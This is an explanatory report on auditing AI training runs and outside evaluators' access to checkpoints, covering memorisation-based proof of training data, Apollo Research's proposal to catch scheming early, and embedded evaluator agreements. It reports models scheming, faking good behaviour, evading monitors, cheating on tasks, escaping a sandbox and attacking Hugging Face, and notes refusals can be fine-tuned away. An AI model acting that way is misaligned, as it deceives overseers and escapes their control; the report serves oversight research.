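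4. The auditor checks that the first checkpoint follows from the seed and that the last one matches the model under audit.
5. For each segment, the auditor tests whether the model briefly memorised the data that the developer claims to have used.
6. The auditor retrains some segments from their opening checkpoints and compares the results with the checkpoints that should follow.

The memorisation test in step 5 uses the fact that a model is slightly better at predicting text it has just trained on than similar text it has never seen. The loss is the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower loss means better predictions. For a given checkpoint,

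memorisation = loss on similar unseen text − loss on the claimed text

The auditor computes memorisation, the loss on unseen text minus the loss on the claimed text, at the start and end of the training segment and looks for a rise. Suppose both losses are 3.00 at the start. By the end, the loss on the claimed text has fallen to 2.90 and the loss on the unseen text to 2.98, so memorisation has risen from 0 to 0.08. If the developer had trained on other data, both losses would have fallen by about the same amount and memorisation would have stayed near 0.

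The memorisation test takes much less compute than retraining, so an auditor can run it on every segment and use the results to choose which ones to retrain. Retraining only a few segments at random can easily miss a fraud. If one of 100 segments is false and the auditor retrains ten at random, the chance of including the false one is only 10%, and the retraining uses about a tenth of the compute of the original run.

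Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested their methods on a small GPT-2 model and on published Pythia checkpoints. The methods caught a wide range of attacks, including all those then known against proof-of-learning, an earlier scheme. They detect missing data better than extra data. An auditor can detect that the developer left out text it claims to have used, because the model won't have memorised it, but can't test for memorisation of text that the developer never disclosed. A few hundred secret examples that plant a backdoor might change the weights so little during a training segment that the auditor would miss them even after retraining that segment.

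#### Why the procedure needs saved checkpoints

The memorisation fades as training continues, so the final model contains little trace of most segments. Retraining is also less reliable without intermediate checkpoints. Computer chips round numbers slightly differently, and these differences grow over a long run, so an auditor who repeated the whole run from the seed could end with clearly different weights even if the developer was honest. Over a short segment the differences stay small, and the auditor can begin the next segment from the developer's own checkpoint.

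A developer that deletes its intermediate checkpoints therefore makes this kind of proof impossible, even if it keeps all its data and code. Storing them is a modest expense. The released file for gpt-oss-120b is 60.8 GiB, so 100 files of that size would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. Training checkpoints are several times larger, because they hold the weights at higher precision and include the training algorithm's internal state.

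#### Later methods

Later researchers have tried to make the comparison exact. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh have the developer calculate at higher precision than necessary, round the results and record the rounding decisions that might differ on another chip. An auditor with a different type of chip can then reproduce the weights exactly. If the auditor's results differ from the developer's, the two can compare hashes of their checkpoints to find the first step where the runs diverged. The method worked for an image classifier and GPT-2.

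The method still requires the auditor to see the data and repeat the training. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid both by letting the developer prove mathematically, without revealing the data, that it did the calculation correctly. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues built such a system, called Kaizen, in 2024. An auditor could check its proof in a fraction of a second, but producing the proof took about 15 minutes for each training step of an image classifier with 10 million weights. Neither demonstration came close to the size of a frontier model such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Another approach is to have secure hardware record the training as it happens.

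All these methods verify that a particular run produced a particular model, but they don't show whether the run was safe. Somebody still has to read the data and examine the checkpoints, and few outsiders have had the chance to do that for a frontier model.

### Apollo Research's proposal for training-run assessments

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that independent evaluators do this work during post-training. Its main concern is scheming, which it defines as an AI covertly pursuing misaligned goals while hiding its intentions or abilities. It argues that tests of a final model will miss a schemer only if the model is both careful enough never to misbehave visibly while its developers can catch it and too hard to understand for anyone to predict from its reasoning what it would do in other situations. Such a model might have been easier to catch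 earlier in training, before it became careful or its reasoning became hard to understand.

Apollo Research's case for assessing earlier checkpoints depends mainly on whether they would give earlier warning of scheming, and it admits to being very uncertain about this. Scheming might develop without any visible sign at any stage, in which case looking at earlier checkpoints wouldn't help. But Apollo considers an earlier warning likely enough to justify the assessments. It plans to carry them out itself, so it has an interest in their adoption.

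The proposal has three steps, which can begin with little access and go deeper as trust grows.

**Checkpoint tests.** The evaluator tests intermediate checkpoints without seeing any training data. In the simpler form, the developer runs a fixed set of tests from the evaluator and returns the results. In the more useful form, the evaluator questions the checkpoints through an interface and can follow up on anything suspicious. The tests check for signs such as seeking power, pursuing long-term goals, or behaving well in training only to avoid being changed. These signs might appear partway through post-training and no longer be visible by the end.

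The evaluator needs to read the model's raw reasoning, which competitors could use in bulk to train their own models. Apollo Research suggests keeping the work on the developer's computers and limiting how much data can leave them. It thinks developers can and should start with the simpler form right away.

To find out whether a model faked good behaviour during its real training, where it may have been rewarded for doing so many times, an evaluator has to inspect the SFT examples, the RL tasks and reward models, and the model's recorded attempts at those tasks. A checkpoint test can only show that the model fakes good behaviour in the evaluator's own scenarios. Inspecting the data can also help explain the cause. A faulty set of examples is fairly easy to fix, but a general pressure across hundreds of RL tasks is much harder to remove, so developers in a hurry have an incentive to conclude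 that the examples are at fault.

This material is among the most valuable a developer owns, so the proposal starts with limited sharing. The developer could pick two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently and share only the data the model was trained on between them, or share data from an old run that competitors would learn less from. The developer could also run an AI grader on its private data, using the evaluator's instructions, and return only the scores. However, the evaluator would almost certainly have to see some raw data to write good instructions.

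In a **process review**, the developer documents what it noticed during training and how it responded. Suppose it sees alarming reasoning from the model, adds training examples of more pleasant reasoning, and repeats this whenever the problem returns. Each step may be sensible, but after enough rounds the developer has in effect trained the model to hide its alarming thoughts. This would not be clear from the final model or the training data, because they don't show why the developer added the examples. Developers may find it easier to share a log of their decisions than the data, since the log reveals less commercially valuable detail. How to judge the log is still an unsolved problem, because nobody knows how much correction of this kind is too much.

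#### The difficulties

Evaluators need experience with real training runs to develop good methods, but developers have little reason to give them access until those methods exist. Nobody has yet seen a clear case of scheming emerge in ordinary training, so even an evaluator with complete access wouldn't know exactly what to look for. Evaluators could practice on model organisms, though these may not resemble real cases well.

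Short secrets are the hardest to keep confidential. A developer can limit how much data leaves its computers, but an evaluator who learns a new training technique can't forget it. The usual remedy is a confidentiality agreement, so deeper inspections would suit embedded evaluators, who work inside the company under such agreements.

Apollo Research also doubts that assessments would catch enough ordinary mistakes to justify their expense. Developers already look for faults that make their models less capable, and they know their own systems far better than an outsider does. Outside evaluators are needed for the faults that developers have less commercial reason to look for. However, an assessment can run alongside training, so it needn't delay a release as tests of the final model can.

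The proposal leaves open how an evaluator would know that the checkpoints, data and logs are genuine and complete. A developer could omit the checkpoint with the most alarming results or an abandoned branch of training. The commitments in proof-of-training-data would help. If developers had to publish a hash of each checkpoint when they saved it, they could not alter a checkpoint later without being noticed, and a gap in the regular sequence would be visible. Hashes reveal almost nothing about the weights, so a developer could start publishing them well before agreeing to let anyone inspect the checkpoints.

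## Why do developers withhold base checkpoints, and how good are the reasons?

A developer can publish a hash to commit to a checkpoint without releasing it. Some developers publish the base checkpoint itself, and a few publish checkpoints from throughout training. Developers that withhold the base rarely explain why, so outsiders mostly have to infer the reasons from published work on model releases in general.

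### Who releases what

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer their strongest models only through interfaces and publish none of the checkpoints behind them. For models whose weights are published, *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from open-source models, which also come with their training data and code.

According to *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026), "many companies only share their fine-tuned models these days". Moonshot AI may have stopped releasing base models too. Its *Kimi-K2* collection on Hugging Face (2025) includes a base model and chat versions, but the model card for *Kimi K3*, the 2.8-trillion-weight model that followed in July 2026, lists a single model and no base.

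Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model may descend from an earlier K3 checkpoint that nobody outside the company has, rather than from the public K3. Moonshot calls it a post-trained version of K3, but the company also changed the midtraining data, and midtraining normally comes before post-training.

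Other developers still publish bases. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, offers one for each of its two V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion weights. It stores the bases mostly at 8 bits per weight and the final models partly at 4, so an auditor who subtracts one from the other will measure the effects of rounding as well as training. The Canadian company Cohere released a small multilingual model, Tiny Aya, as a base and four chat versions, under a licence that allows only non-commercial use.

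Developers have often already trained a base model on instruction data by the time they publish it. Ettinger and colleagues included some in the training data for Olmo 3 Base, and VentureBeat describes this as typical of the later phases of pretraining. The American start-up Arcee AI unusually released a checkpoint from before those phases. In January 2026, it published three versions of its 400-billion-weight Trinity Large: a lightly post-trained chat model, a base trained on 17 trillion tokens, and "TrueBase", which it saved at 10 trillion tokens, before training on any instruction data.

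The card for the later base, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base*, describes it as "prior to any instruction tuning". It may still have been trained on instruction data, because a developer can mix example conversations into pretraining without a separate instruction-tuning stage. An auditor who wants to know where an assistant-like habit came from would do better with TrueBase. But the two checkpoints also differ by seven trillion tokens of other text and by the learning-rate anneal, a late phase in which training makes smaller and smaller changes to the weights.

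The most open projects publish the series of checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which also made Olmo 3, announced five such base models in *Introducing Olmicro* on 30 November 2026, ranging from 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. Two days later, the European consortium OpenEuroLLM released Prelude 9B. According to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026), researchers can download checkpoints from earlier in training and match them to the training logs, but the data for the final phase is not yet public.

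| Model | Final model | Base | Earlier pretraining checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Interface only | Withheld | Withheld |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Public | Withheld | Withheld |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Public | None listed | None listed |
| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | Public | Public | None listed |
| Trinity Large (Arcee AI) | Public preview | Public | One, at 10 trillion tokens |
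| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | Public | Public | Public |
| Prelude 9B (OpenEuroLLM) | The release is itself a base | Public | Public |

### Misuse of a model that does not refuse

The most obvious reason to withhold a base checkpoint is that it has had little or no training to refuse harmful requests. How good this reason is depends on what attackers can already get.

#### When the final weights are public

OpenAI concedes in the gpt-oss card that determined attackers could fine-tune the released models to get past refusals, and that it could not then add safeguards or revoke access. It therefore judged the release by what the model could do after an attacker fine-tuned it. It also compared an adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b with existing open models that had not been fine-tuned this way. On most biology tests, at least one of them came close, so OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly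 advance the biology capabilities of open models.

The same comparison makes the base of gpt-oss-120b look fairly harmless. An attacker already has the final model and can remove its refusals. This is routine, and Hurtado's audit could draw on 57 public models with their refusals removed. The final model is also more useful to an attacker than the base, because post-training taught it to reason at length and use software. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, so the base should lack that material too.

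The argument is stronger when a developer removes an ability after pretraining instead of teaching the model to refuse. If the developer makes the final model unlearn some hazardous biology, the base model still has that knowledge. Publishing the base would save an attacker the work of restoring it, although O'Brien and colleagues found that this usually takes only a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

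Moonshot's cuts to its hacking data are a clearer case. The version of K3.1 Pro that it trained without the cuts scored higher on the exploit tasks than the released one, so publishing it would defeat the purpose of the cuts. But that version isn't a base checkpoint. A checkpoint from before midtraining would never have seen the security texts that Moonshot removed from that stage, and would probably be much worse at hacking than either version. For an open-weight model, then, misuse is a reason to withhold checkpoints that are more dangerous than the final model, and the base usually isn't one of them.

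#### When the final model is closed

None of this applies to a closed model such as Claude or GPT, which an attacker can reach only through an interface where the developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Publishing the base checkpoint would permanently put most of the model's knowledge outside these controls.

The attacker would still have to turn the base into something useful. Post-training took only about nine days for the largest Olmo 3, which suggests that a well-funded group could manage it. But post-training has been growing. Moonshot used substantially more computation to post-train K3.1 Pro than K3, and the uncut version's score on the exploit tasks was nearly three times K3's. The base of a frontier model is therefore probably much less dangerous than a stolen helpful-only version, but that is a weak reason to release weights that nobody can recall.

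A developer could measure the misuse risk instead of assuming it. It could fine-tune the closed model's base for the harm in question and compare the result with the best open models, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the fine-tuned base were much more capable, the misuse argument would be a decisive reason not to publish the base.

### Exposure of data and training methods

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis pointed out that the company had used only publicly known components in the architecture. Fortune (2025) reports his view that this was deliberate, since it let OpenAI release a useful model without leaking what powers its proprietary ones. Once the final weights are public, anyone can read the architecture from them. The base model has essentially the same architecture, so releasing it too would reveal almost nothing more about the design.

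Releasing the base reveals how it differs from the deployed model. Jun and No's tests showed that fine-tuning documents are much easier to identify with the base than without it. A rival could use this comparison to learn what a developer trained on, and a publisher could use it in a copyright claim. A base may also be easier to prompt into continuing a book, as Morris's retrained gpt-oss-20b did with three books. Developers that used text they had no right to use therefore have a particular motive to withhold the base, and outsiders have a lot to gain from seeing it in such cases.

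In general, publishing a base checkpoint exposes the same information that makes it useful to auditors. If comparing a chat model with its base revealed the developer's recipe, the comparison would be a very good auditing method and a serious commercial leak. So far, comparisons of full chat training have recovered only general properties, such as a tendency to use emoji. It would be inconsistent to argue both that the base is useless for audits because post-training is too broad to decode, and that publishing it would give competitors the recipe. The exposure and the benefit to auditors can differ when someone has a precise question, such as whether a certain set of documents was in the fine-tuning data.

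Developers seem to protect data more than weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Lambert notes that even NVIDIA, which publishes much of the data for its Nemotron models, withholds some. DeepSeek publishes bases even though it is not a fully open-source developer in Lambert's sense, so secrecy about data is a weak reason for withholding a base.

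### Copying by competitors

Competitors can copy a model by training on its answers, which is called distillation. According to the software vendor Miraflow, Anthropic accused Moonshot in February 2026 of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate millions of conversations with Claude for distillation, and made similar accusations against DeepSeek and MiniMax. The accusations suggest that Anthropic takes copying seriously, but they concern a finished assistant's answers. A base model's outputs are poor training data for a chat model because a base model does not reliably answer questions.

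Releasing a base model's weights lets a competitor skip pretraining and do its own post-training. DeepSeek did this openly with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B base. The model card for Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* lists downstream fine-tuning among the intended uses and describes the checkpoint as having no built-in alignment or instruction format. Even when the final weights are public, a base has some value to a rival, which would otherwise have to train over another developer's assistant. If the final model is closed, the base would save the rival nearly the whole cost of pretraining.

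This is probably the strongest commercial reason, and a licence only partly addresses it. Cohere's terms stop law-abiding competitors from selling products built on Tiny Aya, but would be hard to enforce against a company that trained on the weights in private.

A base can also stay commercially valuable for longer than one product. The Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. *Base Models Stopped Being the Bottleneck*, by the blogger adlrocha, says that it uses the same base as GLM-5.2. If Zhipu had published that base with GLM-5.2, competitors could have started work on their own version of GLM-5.3.

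Once a developer has moved on to a new base, the old one has much less worth copying. The misuse argument also weakens with time, because the risk of releasing a base should be judged against the open models already available. Mozilla estimates that open models can complete tasks of the same length about four months after closed ones. The lag may be longer for dangerous abilities, especially if more developers cut hacking data as Moonshot did, so a developer would have to test for those abilities separately. But both reasons support delaying a base's release more than withholding it forever.

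### Theft, and use by a vetted auditor

The risk of theft matters when a developer wants to keep a checkpoint secret and an auditor wants to use it. Sending the auditor a copy creates a second place to steal it from. If the auditor queries the checkpoint on the developer's servers instead, no copy leaves, and the remaining risk is that someone abuses the access set up for the auditor. Theft is not a reason against publishing a checkpoint, since anyone could then download it.

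A developer can allow this kind of use without publishing the checkpoint, as OpenAI did when it let some outside researchers query the base version of GPT-4 through an interface. Limiting access in this way also weakens the other objections. Competitors get no weights to build on, and the public cannot misuse a checkpoint that only a few vetted people can query. Charnock and colleagues consider the extreme case of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, but a base model would be less help with this.

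The risk of exposing a developer's methods is harder to rule out. Charnock and colleagues warn that log-probabilities can reveal details such as the size of a model's internal layers, and that evaluators who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Both risks already exist when an evaluator tests the final model, so sharing the base increases them but doesn't create a new kind of leak. Charnock and colleagues think technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably contain them.

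Vetted use, unlike publication, requires the developer's staff to keep the old checkpoint running, set up accounts and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues list this strain on staff as one of the two main obstacles to wider access. It is a fair reason to limit how many auditors use a checkpoint, or for how long, but a weak reason to refuse all of them.

### Who bears the cost of withholding

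Private access to a base checkpoint helps the evaluators who get it, but everyone else loses a fixed checkpoint on which different groups can run the same test and compare results. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) traces the general problem to closed releases, which developers chose because of commercial concerns and fear of misuse, and which left outsiders without enough access for important safety research.

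The loss of base checkpoints is already visible in ordinary model comparisons. Arcee reported that its Trinity base performed about as well as the base of GLM-4.5, by then an old model. Raschka guesses that Arcee did not compare Trinity with newer bases because so many companies no longer share them.

Public checkpoints also let outsiders catch mistakes. Altaf, for example, found that the OLMo 2 base was not its chat model's ancestor. An evaluator under a confidentiality agreement might have found the same error in a private pair of models, but other researchers could not have checked the finding or corrected earlier work that relied on the wrong file.

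Independent researchers can study fully open models instead, but the largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has nearly 90 times as many. DeepSeek's larger base is much closer to Kimi K3 in size, but many university groups could not run it. At 8 bits per weight, its weights alone take up about 1.6 terabytes, which would fill the memory of twenty 80-gigabyte graphics processors.

Commercial demand is unlikely to persuade developers to release base checkpoints. The Hugging Face page for Kimi K2 listed 4,700 downloads for the base and 96,300 for the first chat version. The people who want a base are mostly researchers and other developers, so a company that withholds one will hear few complaints from customers.

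## What access do outside evaluators have now?

A few vetted evaluators get far more access than the public. Before a major release, developers of closed models usually let outside groups query one or more versions through an interface for a few days to several weeks. Some evaluators now also work inside the companies, with access to internal data and, under some agreements, to checkpoints from a training run. None of the accounts below mentions an evaluator using a pretrained base checkpoint.

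### What developers supplied in 2025

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, collected developers' statements about external testing, partly through a survey. The table shows the deepest access each developer described. The duration for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from Charnock and colleagues.

| Developer and model | Versions supplied | Longest access | Right to publish |
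|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Snapshots from before release | Less than a week | After company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Early checkpoints, launch candidates, and a "helpful-only" or base model | Two to three weeks | Freely for tests of the released model, with approval for earlier work |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | A preview with safety filters off | Three to five weeks | Google's own staff wrote the reports |
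| xAI, Grok 4 | A "helpful-only" or base model | More than five weeks | After company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai (Zhipu), GLM-4.6 | A "helpful-only" or base model | Not stated | Freely after release |

The institute found no mention of such testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai each gave an answer that groups helpful-only models and base models together, though the two are very different. They probably meant helpful-only models, because their outside testers were mostly measuring dangerous abilities. Only a base model would show what post-training as a whole changed.

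The early checkpoints of GPT-5 are more interesting for an audit of training. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in July that assessors had also received early checkpoints of o3, and it dates the practice back to GPT-4. An evaluator with both an early checkpoint and the launch candidate can see whether a behaviour changed between them. But OpenAI didn't say how early the checkpoints were, and one from the last week of post-training would reveal little about the months before it.

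Google and xAI gave evaluators higher query limits than ordinary customers get. Query limits can prevent evaluators from comparing rare behaviour, because such comparisons may take tens of thousands of answers.

### Evaluations in 2026

In June 2026, METR, an experienced evaluator, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI gave it access through an interface to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). OpenAI also supplied a guide to its coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. The name "railfree" suggests a version without guardrails, which would be closer to a helpful-only model than to a base model.

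METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours counting cheating as failure and more than 270 hours counting it as success. METR considers neither figure robust. To judge whether the model could fully automate AI research, METR relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had measured and shared.

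METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR has also tried arrangements that don't depend on a release. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including raw reasoning, and described how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR (2026) also reviewed the unredacted text of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, so it could assess the redactions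 as well as the argument.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, 12 of them made in partnership with developers. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, which METR could test without the developers' involvement because their weights are public.

#### Has anyone used a true base checkpoint?

There is no public sign that any outside evaluator has had access to the base checkpoint of a recent closed model. METR does not list a base checkpoint among the versions of GPT-5.6 Sol it received. Anthropic may give evaluators a version of Mythos 5.1 without harmlessness training, but that version could still have gone through the rest of post-training.

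OpenAI let some outside researchers query the base version of GPT-4, which is still the clearest known case of a developer providing this kind of access. It doesn't show that anyone used the base to audit the final model. When the developer of an open-weight model also publishes the base, as DeepSeek does, evaluators can compare the two models without asking permission.

### What counts as "appropriate" access?

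Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model has already been shown to be comparably safe or the company can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, evaluators should get enough access, information, time and other resources, such as computing power. The examples of access include activations, gradients, logits, reasoning traces and the versions of the model with the fewest safety mitigations, and the examples of information include relevant training data and past test results. Signatories also can't store or analyse the test prompts and answers without the evaluators' permission.

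On a literal reading, the version with the fewest safety mitigations could be the base checkpoint, because developers add most safety measures later. But a developer could reasonably offer a helpful-only model instead. The examples don't mention checkpoints from before or during post-training, so an evaluator who wants one would have to argue that the audit needs it.

The Code requires "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or "more innovative" processes. It doesn't explain which kinds of access each of these involves. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels that they believe match the three standards:

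| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the Code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | A release with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

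By this classification, METR had only black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol, because Charnock and colleagues count reasoning traces as black-box. But METR also received questionnaire answers and incident reports that went beyond minimal information, so the evaluation doesn't fit a single level.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how much confidence an audit justifies. They recommend AAL-1, which corresponds to the best practice of January 2026, as a baseline for all frontier developers, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company they audit.

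Deep access doesn't guarantee high assurance. Without attestation, even an auditor with the full weights of an earlier checkpoint would have to trust the developer about where those weights came from, and the higher assurance levels are meant to reduce that kind of trust.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example because the developer has changed the model. At the pace of Anthropic's recent releases, findings about its models might need renewing several times a year.

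### The move to embedded evaluators

In September 2026, the heads of several leading companies called for evaluators to work inside AI developers. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. His promise came after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic made a similar pledge. An open letter published that month, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), also cites statements by Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

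More than 100 people signed the letter, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five minimum conditions:

- Evaluators are independent. The company doesn't own or govern them, has no other significant business with them and doesn't make payment depend on their findings.
- The company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree.
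- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- The company doesn't retaliate against evaluators for unwelcome findings, and their funding doesn't depend on its goodwill.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

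Under the last condition, evaluators would get earlier checkpoints whenever the developer's own risk assessors use them. Anthropic compared early and late snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, so an embedded evaluator studying the same question should have been able to compare them too. But evaluators still wouldn't get a checkpoint that the developer has deleted or that its own assessors never examine.

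Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they have too few resources or their findings don't affect decisions. It proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or falsify.

#### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with four outside organisations. The details below come from the organisations' announcements and from OpenAI's terms as quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

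| Organisation | What it will examine | Access | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and records of training interventions | It can't publish what employees say without confirmation |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Sampling from relevant checkpoints, plus records of the run | The first phase focuses on one run |
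| Goodfire | Training runs, using the models' internals | Analysis of model internals by embedded researchers | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | It can't publish results about internal-only models |

METR and Apollo Research have the access terms most relevant to earlier checkpoints. If METR finds misbehaviour late in the RL run, it can sample from earlier checkpoints to see when the behaviour appeared, then read the records of what the model was doing then. Apollo Research can also examine how OpenAI intervened during training, which Apollo had argued for in its proposal for training-run assessments.

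The announced terms describe these checkpoints only as "relevant" or "selected", and neither agreement guarantees access to the pretrained base. METR may be able to sample from the model the RL run started from, but models have often already been through SFT before a large RL run.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. If they all work full time, they will spend nearly four times as much staff time as METR spent on its autumn assessment of Anthropic. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on how the risk of scheming changes during post-training.

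Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter pilot. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December, and a more complete assessment is planned for early 2027. It accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment. Transluce can request more access during the pilot and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

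#### Is this "employee-like" access?

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. She argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

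OpenAI says that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can seek official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covers some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

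Access to checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest RL run goes well beyond querying a release candidate, but it is still less than an employee has, since an employee doing the same work could ask any colleague about it. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a separate agreement with the White House and didn't mention Altman's commitment.

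The agreements also fall short of some of the AI Evaluator Forum's other conditions. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact any non-public information, a much broader category than the critical interests in the letter. Transluce does have direct access to an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete report. The public won't see results about internal-only models, even if those are the most capable or worrying ones that Transluce tests. If OpenAI counts unreleased checkpoints as internal-only models, this restriction could also prevent Transluce from publishing a comparison between a released model and its predecessor.

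Goodfire will publish some findings, but it mainly provides them to OpenAI's researchers so they can make safety improvements. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may be very useful to OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence for outsiders than an assessment designed to inform them.

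#### The year-end commitment

The White House agreement is a voluntary accord from September, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In early December the companies agreed to dates for its commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each will hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

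The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, regardless of how much access it gives the auditor. Microsoft is not among the six signatories, although its chief executive had called for embedded evaluators in September.

### Could tests of the final checkpoint have caught recent incidents?

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators have often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, whereas incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development.

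A test just before release can't prevent something that has already happened. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5 only after it had been deployed broadly inside the company. But a developer could fix the timing without embedding evaluators if it let them query a checkpoint before its own staff began to use it widely. xAI and Z.ai both said that their external tests had finished before broad internal deployment.

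A test of a final checkpoint could also have warned that models of this kind were likely to break rules. METR, using only an interface, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tasks more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same software. Outside testers saw Mythos 5.1 get past its sandbox. Such tests can't predict a particular attack, but they can show that a developer needs stronger controls before using the next model internally. Apollo's claim is right about preventing the incidents but too strong if "caught" includes finding the underlying tendency.

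Embedding evaluators is most valuable for risks that depend on the company rather than the model. Apollo's examples are whether monitoring covers every internal use of a model and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. An evaluator couldn't learn either from any checkpoint. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR and the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

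In May, Apollo Research (2026) argued that external evaluators need white-box access because of evaluation awareness. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But if a later model misbehaves much less, METR says, ordinary testing before release can't show whether it has merely learned to evade monitoring. Earlier checkpoints and training records could help evaluators find out.

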